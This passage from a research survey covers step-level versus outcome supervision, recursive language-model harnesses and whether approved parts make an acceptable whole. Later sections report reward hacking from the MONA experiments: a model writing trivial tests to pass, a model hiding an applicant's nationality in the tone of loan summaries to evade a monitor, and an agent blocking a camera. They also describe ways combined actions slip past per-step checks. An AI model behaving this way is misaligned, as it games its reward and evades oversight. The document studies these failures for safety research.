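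This seems to conflict with the way errors add up over a long chain. Part of the explanation is that longer chains also contain more labels. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) adds another. A single model that fits all the training chains may need more examples as chains get longer. But if several models train on different random samples of the data, most of them will usually be right at any given step, even if different ones are wrong at different steps. Choosing each token by majority vote therefore means that longer chains no longer require more examples. For chains of 1,000 tokens, 18 models are enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability.

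When the next token is partly random, the known guarantee is weaker. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves that learning a chain of M steps takes no more examples than learning a single step with M times the accuracy.

Training on whole chains of steps doesn't always reduce the number of examples needed. If the rule is one of a finite number N of candidates, about log N examples are enough with or without the steps. The steps may still reduce the computation needed to find the rule, because finding one that fits the final answers can be impractical even when fitting the individual steps is easy.

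All these results assume that the same rule applies at every step and that the class of candidate rules contains it. They also assume that test and training questions come from the same distribution, so they don't cover the unfamiliar lengths and positions that made step-by-step models unreliable.

### Learning a state machine in pieces

A whole chain counts as one example in this theory, but someone has to label all T of its steps. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied whether a learner could learn from fewer labels. They used semiautomata, machines that read one symbol at a time and use a fixed rule to determine the next state from the current state and the symbol read. Parity needs two states, one for an even number of ones so far and one for an odd number.

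The learner doesn't know the rule and has to predict the state after T steps. It can ask for the state at any point, and each answer counts as one label. The table shows how the number of labels grows when the learner has to be right 75% of the time, leaving out constants and most logarithms. Here d is the Natarajan dimension, a version of the VC dimension for more than two outputs.

| What the learner asks for | Growth in the number of labels |
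|---|---|
| Every state in each example | d × T in the worst case |
| Only the final state | d × T in the worst case |
| Selected states, splitting the sequence once | d × √T |
| Selected states, splitting repeatedly | slower than d times any fixed power of T |

Splitting a task doesn't produce these savings by itself, because errors add up across the pieces. With 100 pieces, guaranteeing an error rate below 25% on the whole task requires an error rate below 0.25% on each piece. Ordinary learning needs about 100 times as many examples to reach 0.25% as to reach 25%, which cancels the advantage of shorter pieces.

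Rajaraman and colleagues therefore combine splitting with boosting. The learner trains a rough model on some pieces, trains another with more weight on the pieces that the first got wrong, and continues in this way. The final prediction is a vote among the models. The error falls exponentially with the number of models, so high accuracy takes only a few more. The learner queries every state only in a small selection of short pieces, and elsewhere queries only the states where the pieces meet.

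The exact growth rate for repeated splitting is d × 2^(√log T), with further factors in the exponent, including one of about log log T. With logarithms to base 2 and the remaining constant set to 1, these factors raise the result to 65,536 for a sequence of 65,536 steps, which is no saving. The theorem therefore guarantees a benefit only for extremely long computations, though splitting once could help with shorter ones.

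The second main result concerns reinforcement learning. Suppose a task has 20 blocks of steps, and a model solves each block half the time. It completes all 20 in a row only about once in a million attempts. If a verifier can check the state at the end of each block, the model can retry each block until it succeeds, which takes about 40 block attempts on average. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that training on the successful blocks can produce a model that is accurate on the whole task. The number of attempts needed depends on how often the original model solves a block, not the entire sequence.

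They call this an outcome verifier, but it has to check intermediate states as well as final ones, so it provides much of what process supervision would. A program also joins the short-range models into a long-range one, so no network has to learn how. The theorem is therefore compatible with Krishnamurthy and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning didn't teach a model to link problems that it had only seen separately.

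Semiautomata simplify reasoning in two ways that the researchers acknowledge. The rule is never random, and the current state contains everything relevant about the past. The second simplification holds for the proclamation question, where only the name matters once somebody has found it, but not for a reader halfway through a mathematics textbook, unless the state includes everything the reader has learned.

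### Rewarding steps or results in language models

Language models produce chains of steps, so developers can reward either the steps or the result. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared the two on school mathematics problems. Training on final answers gave about the same rate of wrong answers as training on human step labels, and needed less labelling. But getting the reasoning right required either step labels or a reward model that imitated them. Their best methods reduced the rate of wrong final answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with correct answers, they reduced the share with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

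A year later, Lightman and colleagues reported a clearer advantage for step labels on harder competition problems. They collected about 800,000 step labels and used them to train a reward model, which then picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers.

These two reward models had different training data, so the researchers also ran a smaller, controlled comparison. They sampled up to 200 solutions per problem and used a large reward model in place of human labelers. They trained one small reward model on the large model's labels for individual steps, another on its labels for whole solutions, and a third on whether the final answer was correct. The one trained on steps did best at every amount of data. The one trained on final answers did worst, partly because some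 solutions reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. The model that wrote the solutions stayed the same in all these comparisons, so they show that step labels help a model judge solutions, but not whether step labels help a model learn to write solutions.

#### Whether results contain the same information

If two attempts differ in one step and only one attempt succeeds, that step probably made the difference, so final results can provide evidence about individual steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* applies this idea to a large set of attempts. It treats each attempt's total reward as a sum of unknown step rewards, then looks for the step rewards that best fit the totals. The paper proves that this takes at most polynomially more data than learning from real step rewards, provided that the attempts cover the situations the trained model will encounter and the actions it will take.

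The theorem is surprising because it only requires the data to cover the correct choice at each step, not the complete correct sequence. Take a task with 20 steps and two choices at each, where the situation at a step doesn't depend on earlier choices. Random attempts include the correct choice at a given step half the time, so a model that always chooses correctly makes that choice only twice as often as it appears in the data. The complete correct sequence appears only about once in a million attempts.

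For language models, this advantage may disappear. If the situation is the entire text so far, different chains never reach the same situation, so covering every situation means covering every complete chain. The paper acknowledges this in its analysis of a training method for language models. Its result is more useful where different chains can lead to the same state, as in semiautomata.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that collect their own data by attempting the task. They found a method that works with final rewards in many settings, but they also found a problem with only two steps where learning from final rewards takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* avoids such cases by assuming that the data have good coverage from the start.

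#### Models trained on final rewards

The clearest public evidence from a large reasoning model comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and following a format, without any step labels. During training, its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it learned to write longer solutions and recheck its work. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding steps, but reported that steps in general reasoning were hard to define and check, and that models learned to exploit the reward model.

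So step labels aren't necessary for strong mathematical reasoning when programs can check the answers. This is consistent with the parity results, because the network that failed there had to answer immediately, while R1-Zero could write its own steps. R1-Zero also started from a model that had read many worked solutions in pretraining and could already solve some of the problems. Finally, a correct answer is much stronger evidence of sound steps on a competition problem, which is hard to get right by luck, than on parity, where random steps give the right answer half the time. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) similarly concludes that final rewards can produce reasoning only with the right training data.

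### When step supervision fails

Dividing training into parts can remove the training signal. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a network in which no single layer can represent the parity of more than two bits. Training it one layer at a time gives the first layer a gradient of exactly zero, but training all the layers together worked in small experiments. This example divides the network rather than the task, but the steps prescribed for a task can also suit a model badly, as the machine-readable list states did in He and colleagues' preliminary tests.

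Incorrect step labels can be worse than none, because a model may learn the same mistake at every step. If labelers don't know which steps are correct, developers can estimate this by having a model finish the solution many times from each point and measuring how often it succeeds. One of the two natural ways to turn these success rates into rewards can teach the wrong behaviour.

Suppose a model chooses between two routes, each with two steps. After the first step of the safe route, it succeeds 90% of the time, and the second step doesn't change this. After the first step of the better route, it succeeds only 20% of the time because it usually gets the second step wrong, but the correct second step guarantees success. If the reward for each step is the success rate after it, the safe route earns 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 and the better route earns 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, so the model learns to take the worse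 route. If the reward is the change in the success rate, known as the advantage, the better route earns 0.1 more. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that rewarding the advantage always preserves the best behaviour when the estimates are exact.

Models can also exploit step rewards. If the reward is the number of approved steps, a model can raise it by adding true but useless ones. If the score is the product of each step's probability of being correct, as in Lightman and colleagues' work, every uncertain step lowers it, which may encourage a model to leave steps out.

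Even when every step is labeled correctly, training on the steps may not teach a model how to choose between them. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) examines the path-star task, in which several paths lead away from a starting point and the model has to write the one that ends at a given target. With teacher forcing, the model is given the correct points so far and predicts the next one, so after the first point it only has to follow the path. With five paths of ten points each, a model that guesses the first point and follows the path from there gets 92% of the points right in training but only 20% of the paths right in the test.

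The difficult part is finding which path leads to the target, and the written solution doesn't include that work. Labelling more points on the path would only give the model more practice at following lines. If the solution ran backwards from the target, each step would follow from the one before, as it does in parity.

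## Composing the parts outside the network

A program around the model, called a harness, can do the combining that is so hard for these networks, as with the two questions about the Royal Proclamation. The harness controls the input to each call to the model and what happens to the output.

The code copies "George III" into the second question correctly whichever document the first question was about, so the model doesn't have to apply the composition rule to new combinations. It only has to answer two short questions of a familiar kind. The second question also starts a new pass through the network, so it no longer matters which layers store the year.

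A programmer or a model still has to split the task. If a programmer writes the split, it works only for tasks of that form. If a model splits the task, the way it does so has to generalize to new tasks, even when all the resulting questions are easy.

### Early experiments

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had GPT-3 solve arithmetic problems in parts. Some problems defined functions in terms of other functions, so that finding g(5) might require f(3) and f(7). When GPT-3 listed the values it needed and worked them out in separate calls, it got 22.0% of the simplest problems right, compared with 2.8% when it answered directly. With two more levels of functions, accuracy fell to 0.9%. On mathematical word problems, GPT-3 still scored close to the 20% it would get by guessing. The hard step was often choosing a relation, such as distance equals speed times time, and the worked examples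 left that step out.

Ought later replaced the people in its experiments with language models. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how a developer can improve a split by trial and error. The developer might first have a model find the passage of a medical paper that mentions a placebo, and then describe the placebo from that passage. The developer runs these steps on papers with known answers, checks the intermediate results to find which step failed, and divides or rewrites that step. The method raised accuracy from 25% to 65% on placebo descriptions in new papers, and from 38% to 69% on QASPER, a set of questions about language-processing research. People designed these splits and improved them using correct answers to the whole questions, so the supervision was not limited to the parts.

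Splitting a task can also make a model's reasoning easier to trust. A chain of thought is faithful if the model uses it to reach the answer, and checking the steps reveals little if it doesn't. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of reasoning: an ordinary chain of thought, subquestions answered one after another in the same text, and subquestions answered in separate contexts.

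| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on four sets of questions | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after researchers added mistakes to the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Loss of accuracy when the prompt contained misleading cues | 11.3 points | 16.0 points | 3.6 points |

A misleading cue could be a wrong answer suggested by the user. A call that receives only a subquestion usually doesn't receive the cue, so the cue can't affect its answer. But the call also lacks anything useful in the original question, which may explain the lower accuracy.

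### Recursive language models

A recursive language model writes its own program for each task. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) introduced the method for texts too long for a model to read at once. The harness stores the text as a variable in a Python session. The model writes code to print samples, cut the text into pieces and send questions about these pieces to fresh copies of itself. The replies go into other variables, and the model sees only what its code prints. The model therefore coordinates the work, while the copies answer questions about the pieces.

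*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes recursive calls as a stack of pages where the model reads only the top page. A call adds a page containing only the new question, such as "When did George III die?". Returning the answer removes that page and writes "1820" on the page below. The model never has to read the question about the proclamation and the work on the king's death together.

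Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, tested whether training works better around such a harness. They compared four systems:

| System | Where the long text is | Can it call other copies of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | In the prompt | No |
| Pi, a coding agent | In a file | Yes, by requesting them one at a time |
| CodeAct | In a variable that its code can read | No |
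| Recursive language model | In a variable that its code can read | Yes, from inside its code |

They hypothesize that a good harness keeps every call "locally in-distribution", meaning each call gets a familiar, solvable input even when the whole task is new. They use "familiar" loosely, for any prompt the model can be expected to handle. This could make the hypothesis true by definition, so they also measured whether coordinators reused programs from training and whether the copies answered their parts correctly.

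A counting task called OOLONG shows how this can work. The model receives a long list of unlabelled general-knowledge questions and has to determine, for example, whether questions about places are more common than questions about people. In one training run with 787 questions, the coordinator wrote a program that sent the questions to copies of the model in batches of 20 for labelling, then counted the labels. For a list of 6,374 questions, it wrote much the same program, which made 321 calls instead of 41, and each copy still saw only about 20 questions.

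After training, the copies correctly labelled 85.6% of questions in the short lists and 83.7% in the long ones, close to their accuracy before training. The system had mainly learned how to organise the work. In this task, a comparison of two totals can also be right even when many labels are wrong.

### From short tasks to long ones

Zhang and colleagues trained each system by reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. The table shows scores out of 1 on the long versions, before and after training on a mixture of all six short tasks.

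| Long task | Ordinary model | Pi | CodeAct | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden items (MRCRv2) | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.13 → 0.33 | 0.00 → 0.56 | 0.02 → 0.88 |
| Following links in a graph (GraphWalks) | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.17 → 0.12 | 0.14 → 0.84 | 0.30 → 0.98 |
| Mixed reading tasks (LongBench Pro) | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.26 → 0.40 |
| Labelling and counting (OOLONG) | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.60 |
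| Finding pairs by label (OOLONG-Pairs) | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.34 | 0.18 → 0.75 |
| Choosing the best answer (Ada-LEval) | 0.28 → 0.36 | 0.06 → 0.10 | 0.16 → 0.32 | 0.24 → 0.46 |

Each test had 20 to 115 questions, and the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run, so small differences mean little. But the recursive model's lead is too large and consistent to dismiss for these reasons.

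But its highest scores are weak evidence about composing a model's answers. The 64-fold increase in length was in MRCRv2, where the recursive model almost never called another copy of itself and instead wrote ordinary code that worked on a text of any length. CodeAct, which can't make such calls, also improved greatly on MRCRv2 and GraphWalks. The two OOLONG tasks are better evidence because code can't label the questions. Their long versions were four and eight times longer.

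### From one subject to another

The same programs can work on a new subject. In one experiment, the recursive model was trained to rank 300 tweets by how well they fitted a description, such as tweets that indirectly accused a Gulf monarchy of playing both sides. It was then tested on finding conversations in which an AI claimed that a role it was playing was its real identity. In both cases, the coordinator had a copy score each text from 1 to 10, then sorted the texts by score. The coordinator needed no knowledge of Gulf politics or role-play, because the copies judged the texts.

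The recursive model transferred best in all three experiments of this kind and also after training on the mixture of six short tasks, though its scores after the mixture were still low. On three tasks with new subjects, its scores rose from 0.36 to 0.56, 0.12 to 0.30 and 0.07 to 0.19.

Zhang and colleagues summarise the conditions for transfer in a bound. With scores between 0 and 1,

score on new tasks ≥ score on training tasks − ε_H − ε_L.

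Here ε_H measures how much the coordinator's choice of program changes on the new tasks, and ε_L measures how much the score changes when the same programs run on them. If the training score is 0.90 and these terms are 0.05 and 0.10, the new score is at least 0.75. The bound doesn't establish when either term will be small, but it shows that reusing a good program isn't enough if the copies can't answer the new questions.

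### Where the harnesses failed

Pi showed how a coordinator can repeat a strategy perfectly and still fail. On a short counting task, it told a helper to count the lines labelled "numeric value" with a shell command, although the file contained no labels. The helper reported 12, then 1 line with the other label, and Pi answered that numeric values were more common. This happened to be correct, so Pi received full marks, which reinforced a worthless way of splitting the task. On a file eight times as long, Pi made the same requests, got the same two numbers and gave the same answer, which was now wrong.

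A harness can also make a weak model worse. On eight harder benchmarks, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 22.6% with the text in its prompt and 15.3% as a recursive model. Training on the six short tasks brought the recursive model's average back up to only 22.3%. A stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 30.5% with the text in its prompt and 46.1% as a recursive model. Training on the same short tasks raised the recursive average only to 48.5%, so what the coordinator learned was of limited use on tasks that needed different programs.

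### Training one call at a time

For these harder benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues developed surrogate harness training, which trains one role in the harness on invented tasks. It works as follows:

1. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, studies public examples of a benchmark that are not in the test, along with some of the recursive model's attempts. It proposes a program for solving such tasks.
2. It builds an environment that generates new tasks with different content, which the same kind of program can solve.
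3. A recursive model solves the invented tasks with the proposed program as a hint.
4. The researchers keep attempts that pass a check of the answer and a review by another model.
5. They fine-tune Qwen3.8-27B on the attempts they kept.

In three of the eight environments, a program simulates the calls to other copies by returning prepared answers, with some errors added for realism. In one, the coordinator searches an invented encyclopedia to identify a piece of music from clues about its composer. When it sends out an article to be read, no model reads it, because the program already has a list of the facts in the article. The coordinator can therefore practise searching and combining without anyone running or training a reader.

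The resulting model, RLM-27B, averaged 58.5% on the eight benchmarks, up from 46.1% before training. It sent work to other copies of itself in 97.4% of attempts, up from 43.2%. Reinforcement learning on the same environments without hints reached 52.9%, so examples of a good split helped more than rewards alone.

Scores rose much more on some benchmarks than on others. In five benchmarks, many of the real questions share long phrases with the invented training questions, usually because both use the same question templates or instructions. Scores on these rose by 9.9 to 30.6 points. In the other three, none of the real questions share a 13-word phrase with the training questions, and scores rose by 0.1, 1.7 and 4.8 points. The documents were new in every case, so the shared phrases don't mean that the model had seen the answers. Scores on the last three may also have been harder to improve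 for other reasons, such as the model already scoring 85.3% on one of them. But the method has mostly succeeded in preparing a model for a known type of task, and there is little evidence yet that it helps with types nobody anticipated.

A further experiment tested whether the model could combine whole programs it had learned. The researchers chose 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time when given individually and arranged them in chains of four, with each correct answer unlocking the next task. At that rate, the model would have finished about 90% of chains, but it finished 55.2%. Telling the model to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself after each success lowered this to 47.2%. Fine-tuning it on invented chains that demonstrated the handover raised the rate to 77.5%.

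The model already had the parts and a harness that let it combine them, but it still needed practice combining them. Something similar happened when networks had to combine the parts themselves. The benefit of practice also depended on having the parts, since the same fine-tuning lowered the untrained Qwen3.8-27B's score from 19.3% to 9.9%.

### What came from the parts and what came from the whole

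These experiments are easy to mistake for evidence that supervising parts produces competence on the whole. The training signal came from different places in each:

| Experiment | What the coordinator learned from | Who answered the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks to long ones | Rewards for final answers to short whole tasks | Copies of the model, with no training signal on their answers |
| Surrogate training in five environments | Successful attempts at invented whole tasks | Copies of the model |
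| Surrogate training in three environments | Successful attempts at invented whole tasks | A program with prepared answers |

In the first experiment, the coordinator learned to split tasks because good splits led to correct final answers. This is outcome supervision on short whole tasks. It could still be useful for oversight, because people may be able to judge a 20-page version of a task but not a 2,000-page one. But it doesn't help when even the smallest version is too hard to judge.

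Surrogate training comes closer to decomposed supervision because it trains the coordinator's role separately from the work it hands out. Training in one environment also covered both roles, with 356 examples of finding a reasoning problem hidden in a long text and 1,465 of solving the problem once found. Nobody had to judge an answer to a real task during this training, but the invented tasks still had correct final answers, which helped determine which attempts to keep. No coordinator learned to split a task by practising only its parts.

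The method also moves the difficulty to whoever proposes the program. Claude Opus 5.5 could look at examples of each benchmark and work out a sensible split, but for a city's transit plan, someone would have to know that the split covered everything important before training a model to follow it.

### A million moves without a mistake

If the split is known in advance, no coordinator has to learn anything, and the remaining problem is making every part reliable. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) studied an extreme case, the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

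Each call to the model handled one move. The prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returned the next move and the new position. To correct errors, the program sampled answers to each step until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It also discarded replies that were very long or badly formatted, since these were more likely to be wrong.

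The error arithmetic is simple if the right answer competes with just one wrong answer and the votes are independent. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and the winner needs a lead of k. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the wrong answer winning. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the right answer wins, with k more right votes and k fewer wrong ones. It is therefore (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. Since this is true of every such sequence, the chance that the vote gives the right answer is

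1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each vote is 99.9% accurate, taking only one vote per move makes a perfect solution practically impossible. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes gives about a 35% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right, and requiring a lead of three gives about a 99.9% chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Using gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, the system solved the puzzle without an error.

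This shows that errors don't have to build up over a long task, even when no single call is perfectly reliable. But the model received the strategy in every prompt, and the researchers decided what counted as a step. A short computer program can also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and present the puzzle as a test of execution. They leave open how to find a good way to split a task automatically.

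Voting also requires that the right answer be the most common one at every step. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that this fails in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. Most moves were easy, but at a few positions the model was wrong more than half the time. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a correct result to about 23%. With one move per call and voting, o4-mini solved only 16% of puzzles that needed 168 moves, even though it had the strategy.

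To fix this, they restored some context. When votes disagreed, the model predicted eight moves ahead from the current position and from the one before it, and the program pooled its predictions for the disputed move. This raised success on the 168-move puzzles to 56%. Looking ahead gave the model a chance to detect that a move didn't lead to progress, which it couldn't do when it saw one move at a time.

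### What external composition costs

More calls can mean more computation and longer waits. The Hanoi solution took at least three calls per move, or over three million calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the results on recursive language models, reports redundant calls, badly formatted output and very large increases in time and tokens. Good training can reduce the waste. RLM-27B used about half as many tokens per task as the model it came from. In separate timing tests, however, it took longer on average on all eight benchmarks, probably because it wrote more text, which takes a model longer than reading.

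Some tasks also take a lot of computation to split up. One of the eight benchmarks includes finding contradictory claims in a very long list. If a program cuts the list into 100 batches and checks each batch once, it misses every contradiction between claims in different batches. Checking every pair of batches would take 4,950 calls. RLM-27B made about 614 calls per task on this benchmark and scored 39.8%. The original model scored only 7.9% with the text in its prompt, so reading everything at once isn't necessarily better, even when a task is hard to split.

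The last drawback concerns safety more than computation. Developers have a reason to train the whole system on its final results whenever this makes it perform better. In 2023, Reppert and colleagues expected training on outcomes to overtake process supervision unless researchers built better tools for process supervision. Zhang and colleagues' experiments already train on outcomes to different degrees. With the recursive model, only the coordinator's own text received a training signal, while with Pi the helpers were trained too. If every call is trained on the final result, an answer to a part only has to be useful to the rest of the system, and it could stop being a plain answer that a person can check. Training only the coordinator reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the same network plays both roles and any change to one affects the other.

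## Whether acceptable parts make an acceptable whole

A system can reach a correct answer and still behave unacceptably along the way, such as by overspending or leaking private data. The experiments described so far mostly scored answers, but oversight of AI agents also has to cover their actions. People who can approve an agent's work only in parts need the whole to be acceptable whenever they have approved every part.

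### The part-to-complete hypothesis

Mai and colleagues propose a training scheme that depends on this. It uses three systems:

- A planner, which is more capable than people, splits a task into subtasks and later combines the solutions.
- A human-level model solves each subtask and judges whether the solution fits human values. People keep retraining this model as their values change.
- A verifier applies fixed rules to check whether the combined solution is correct.

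The planner learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the verifier's score plus the sum of the judgments on the parts, so nobody judges whether the complete solution is acceptable. Mai and colleagues rely instead on the part-to-complete generalization hypothesis, their term for the idea that a planner that learns from judgments of the parts will also learn to combine them acceptably. They expect it to learn the intent behind the judgments, much as a strong model can learn the intended task from a weaker model's imperfect feedback.

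Their example is the dinner-booking agent mentioned at the start. It has three functions, which ask a person for their preferred restaurants, find a restaurant that suits everyone, and book a table at a given restaurant. Any judge would approve all three. A good program asks everyone, finds the shared choice and books it. A bad one books a table each time someone names a restaurant, and only then looks for the shared choice. If four friends each name three restaurants and only one is on every list, the good program makes one booking and the bad one makes 12.

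The reward may not distinguish between these programs. If the judge gives each function one point, and the verifier gives one point for a table at a restaurant that suits everyone, both programs earn four points. The planner would have to prefer the good program because of something it learned elsewhere, perhaps from a judge who rejected wasteful bookings within a single subtask. A verifier that also counted bookings would solve the problem, but only if somebody thought to include that rule.

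Mai and colleagues argue that the planner is unlikely to cheat through how it combines the parts, because it would have to satisfy many separate constraints at once. But the bad program satisfies them all easily, since none of them concerns when or how often to call a function.

One of the three remedies they suggest is to limit how the planner combines parts. A ban on nested loops would exclude the bad program, which loops through each person's restaurants inside a loop through the people. But the planner could still make the same 12 bookings by collecting all the names in one loop and booking them in a second.

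The planner could also keep each subtask about as hard as the human-level model can judge, since very simple subtasks leave most of the logic to the combination, where nobody checks it. But if whole tasks get harder and subtasks can't, the added difficulty still has to go into the combination. Mai and colleagues expect more capable planners to combine parts in more complex ways.

Finally, the human-level model could judge a summary of the complete solution. Mai and colleagues concede that this judgment would be imperfect, but hope the planner would still learn the intent. The summary "asks everyone what they like and books a restaurant that suits them all" is true of both programs, so this works only if the summary mentions the other 11 bookings.

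Mai and colleagues propose all of this without experiments, and they say that researchers still need to measure how far the hypothesis holds for different tasks and models.

### Which rules survive combination

Whether approving each step is enough depends partly on the rule people want to enforce. "Never use the delete command" is easy to check step by step, because if no single step uses the command, no sequence of steps does. A ban on a result, such as destroying a file, is harder to check this way. An agent can destroy a file without deleting it by encrypting it in one step and throwing away the key in another.

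A checker who sees only one step at a time can miss a breach of a limit on the total. Suppose an agent may spend up to $100 at a time and $500 in total, and it makes ten purchases of $60 each. Every purchase is acceptable, but together they cost $600. A checker who knew the running total would stop the ninth purchase, which would raise it from $480 to $540. But if five copies of the agent shop separately and each checker knows only one copy's total, the copies could spend $2,500 between them.

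Limiting each of the ten purchases to $50 removes the need for a running total, because together they can then cost at most $500. But this also forbids one purchase of $100 and nine of $20, which would cost only $280 and respect both of the original limits. Making a rule checkable one part at a time can therefore mean rejecting plans that are acceptable as a whole.

Actions that may each be acceptable can together leak data. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes an agent that reads an internal document containing passwords and then sends an email, which could leak them. To catch this, a checker would have to remember what the agent had read. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider characterised exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs, and described them with automata, machines that keep track of a state. For a rule against sending email after reading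 a confidential document, the state could simply be whether the agent has opened one.

Checking whole sequences of actions helps in practice but doesn't catch everything. *SciTrace* (2026) describes a safety system for AI agents that do scientific research. The system judges whole sequences of tool calls and detected 78.8% of the dangerous combinations that single-step monitors had missed.

Other rules are hard to check even with a complete record of one run. An agent that must eventually warn customers about a fault can put this off at every step without any one delay being clearly wrong. Checking fairness requires comparing cases. Suppose people from two towns apply for loans, and all of them have $5,000 to spare each year. One reviewer accepts anyone with at least $4,000, and another requires $6,000. Each reviewer treats equal applicants equally. But if a program sends one town's applications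 to the first reviewer and the other town's to the second, everyone from one town gets a loan and nobody from the other does.

Dwork and Ilvento (2018) showed in *Fairness Under Composition* that classifiers that are fair in isolation don't always form a fair system, and that components that seem unfair can form a fair one. For instance, if one scholarship fund accepts applicants only from one town and another fund accepts them only from a second town, the two funds together could give both towns the same chance. Rejecting every unacceptable part can therefore rule out acceptable wholes and still allow unacceptable ones.

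### Rewarding foresight instead of results

In these examples the parts combine badly by accident or through poor design. Reinforcement learning can make this worse by rewarding a model for finding harmful combinations of approved steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove that reward. It studies multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes at least two steps, none of them enough alone, to earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want.

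Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. At step i, it favours the action that maximises

rᵢ + expected rewards from later steps.

MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, favours the action that maximises

rᵢ + aᵢ.

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward, and aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans if each step looks useful to the overseer, but it gets no credit for secretly preparing a trick that brings more reward later.

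Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. It earned a reward for valid and correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write one easy test ten times. For a problem about sorting numbers, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, it wrote a program that sorted the list. Both methods used the same scoring and differed only in that MONA gave the tests no credit for the program's later success.

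In the second environment, the same model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. Another model penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore earn an average reward of at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

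With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than this while almost never triggering the penalty. It had learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the summary's tone. A Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 got a favourable summary, while the summary for an otherwise identical English applicant stressed how little money was left. A reader could not detect this from either summary alone, but changing only the nationality in the applications greatly reduced the model's score. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference.

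The third environment is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both for twice the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original experiment's published data, that the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning, but after MONA it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

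In the programming and loan tasks, the ordinary agents also received rewards for their individual steps but still combined the steps badly. The planner that Mai and colleagues propose would learn from a total that includes a score for the final result, so it could also gain from finding a harmful combination that passes every check.

#### What MONA costs

With MONA, the agents earned less reward in training, because the method doesn't optimise for total reward. In the programming task, though, their programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. In the loan task, the lost reward was the part that depended on nationality.

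The drawback could be more serious where good plans are hard to recognise in advance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible behaviour if the overseer's foresight is perfect, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the overseer correctly estimates how the expert would fare after each action. When neither condition holds, performance depends on what the overseer can foresee. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because people could still usually detect and correct those systems' cheating.

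Letting the overseer learn from results would improve its foresight but can bring the cheating back. In a version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and based approval on that decision. The agent again learned to slant its summaries. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. People therefore have to choose steps small enough to judge accurately.

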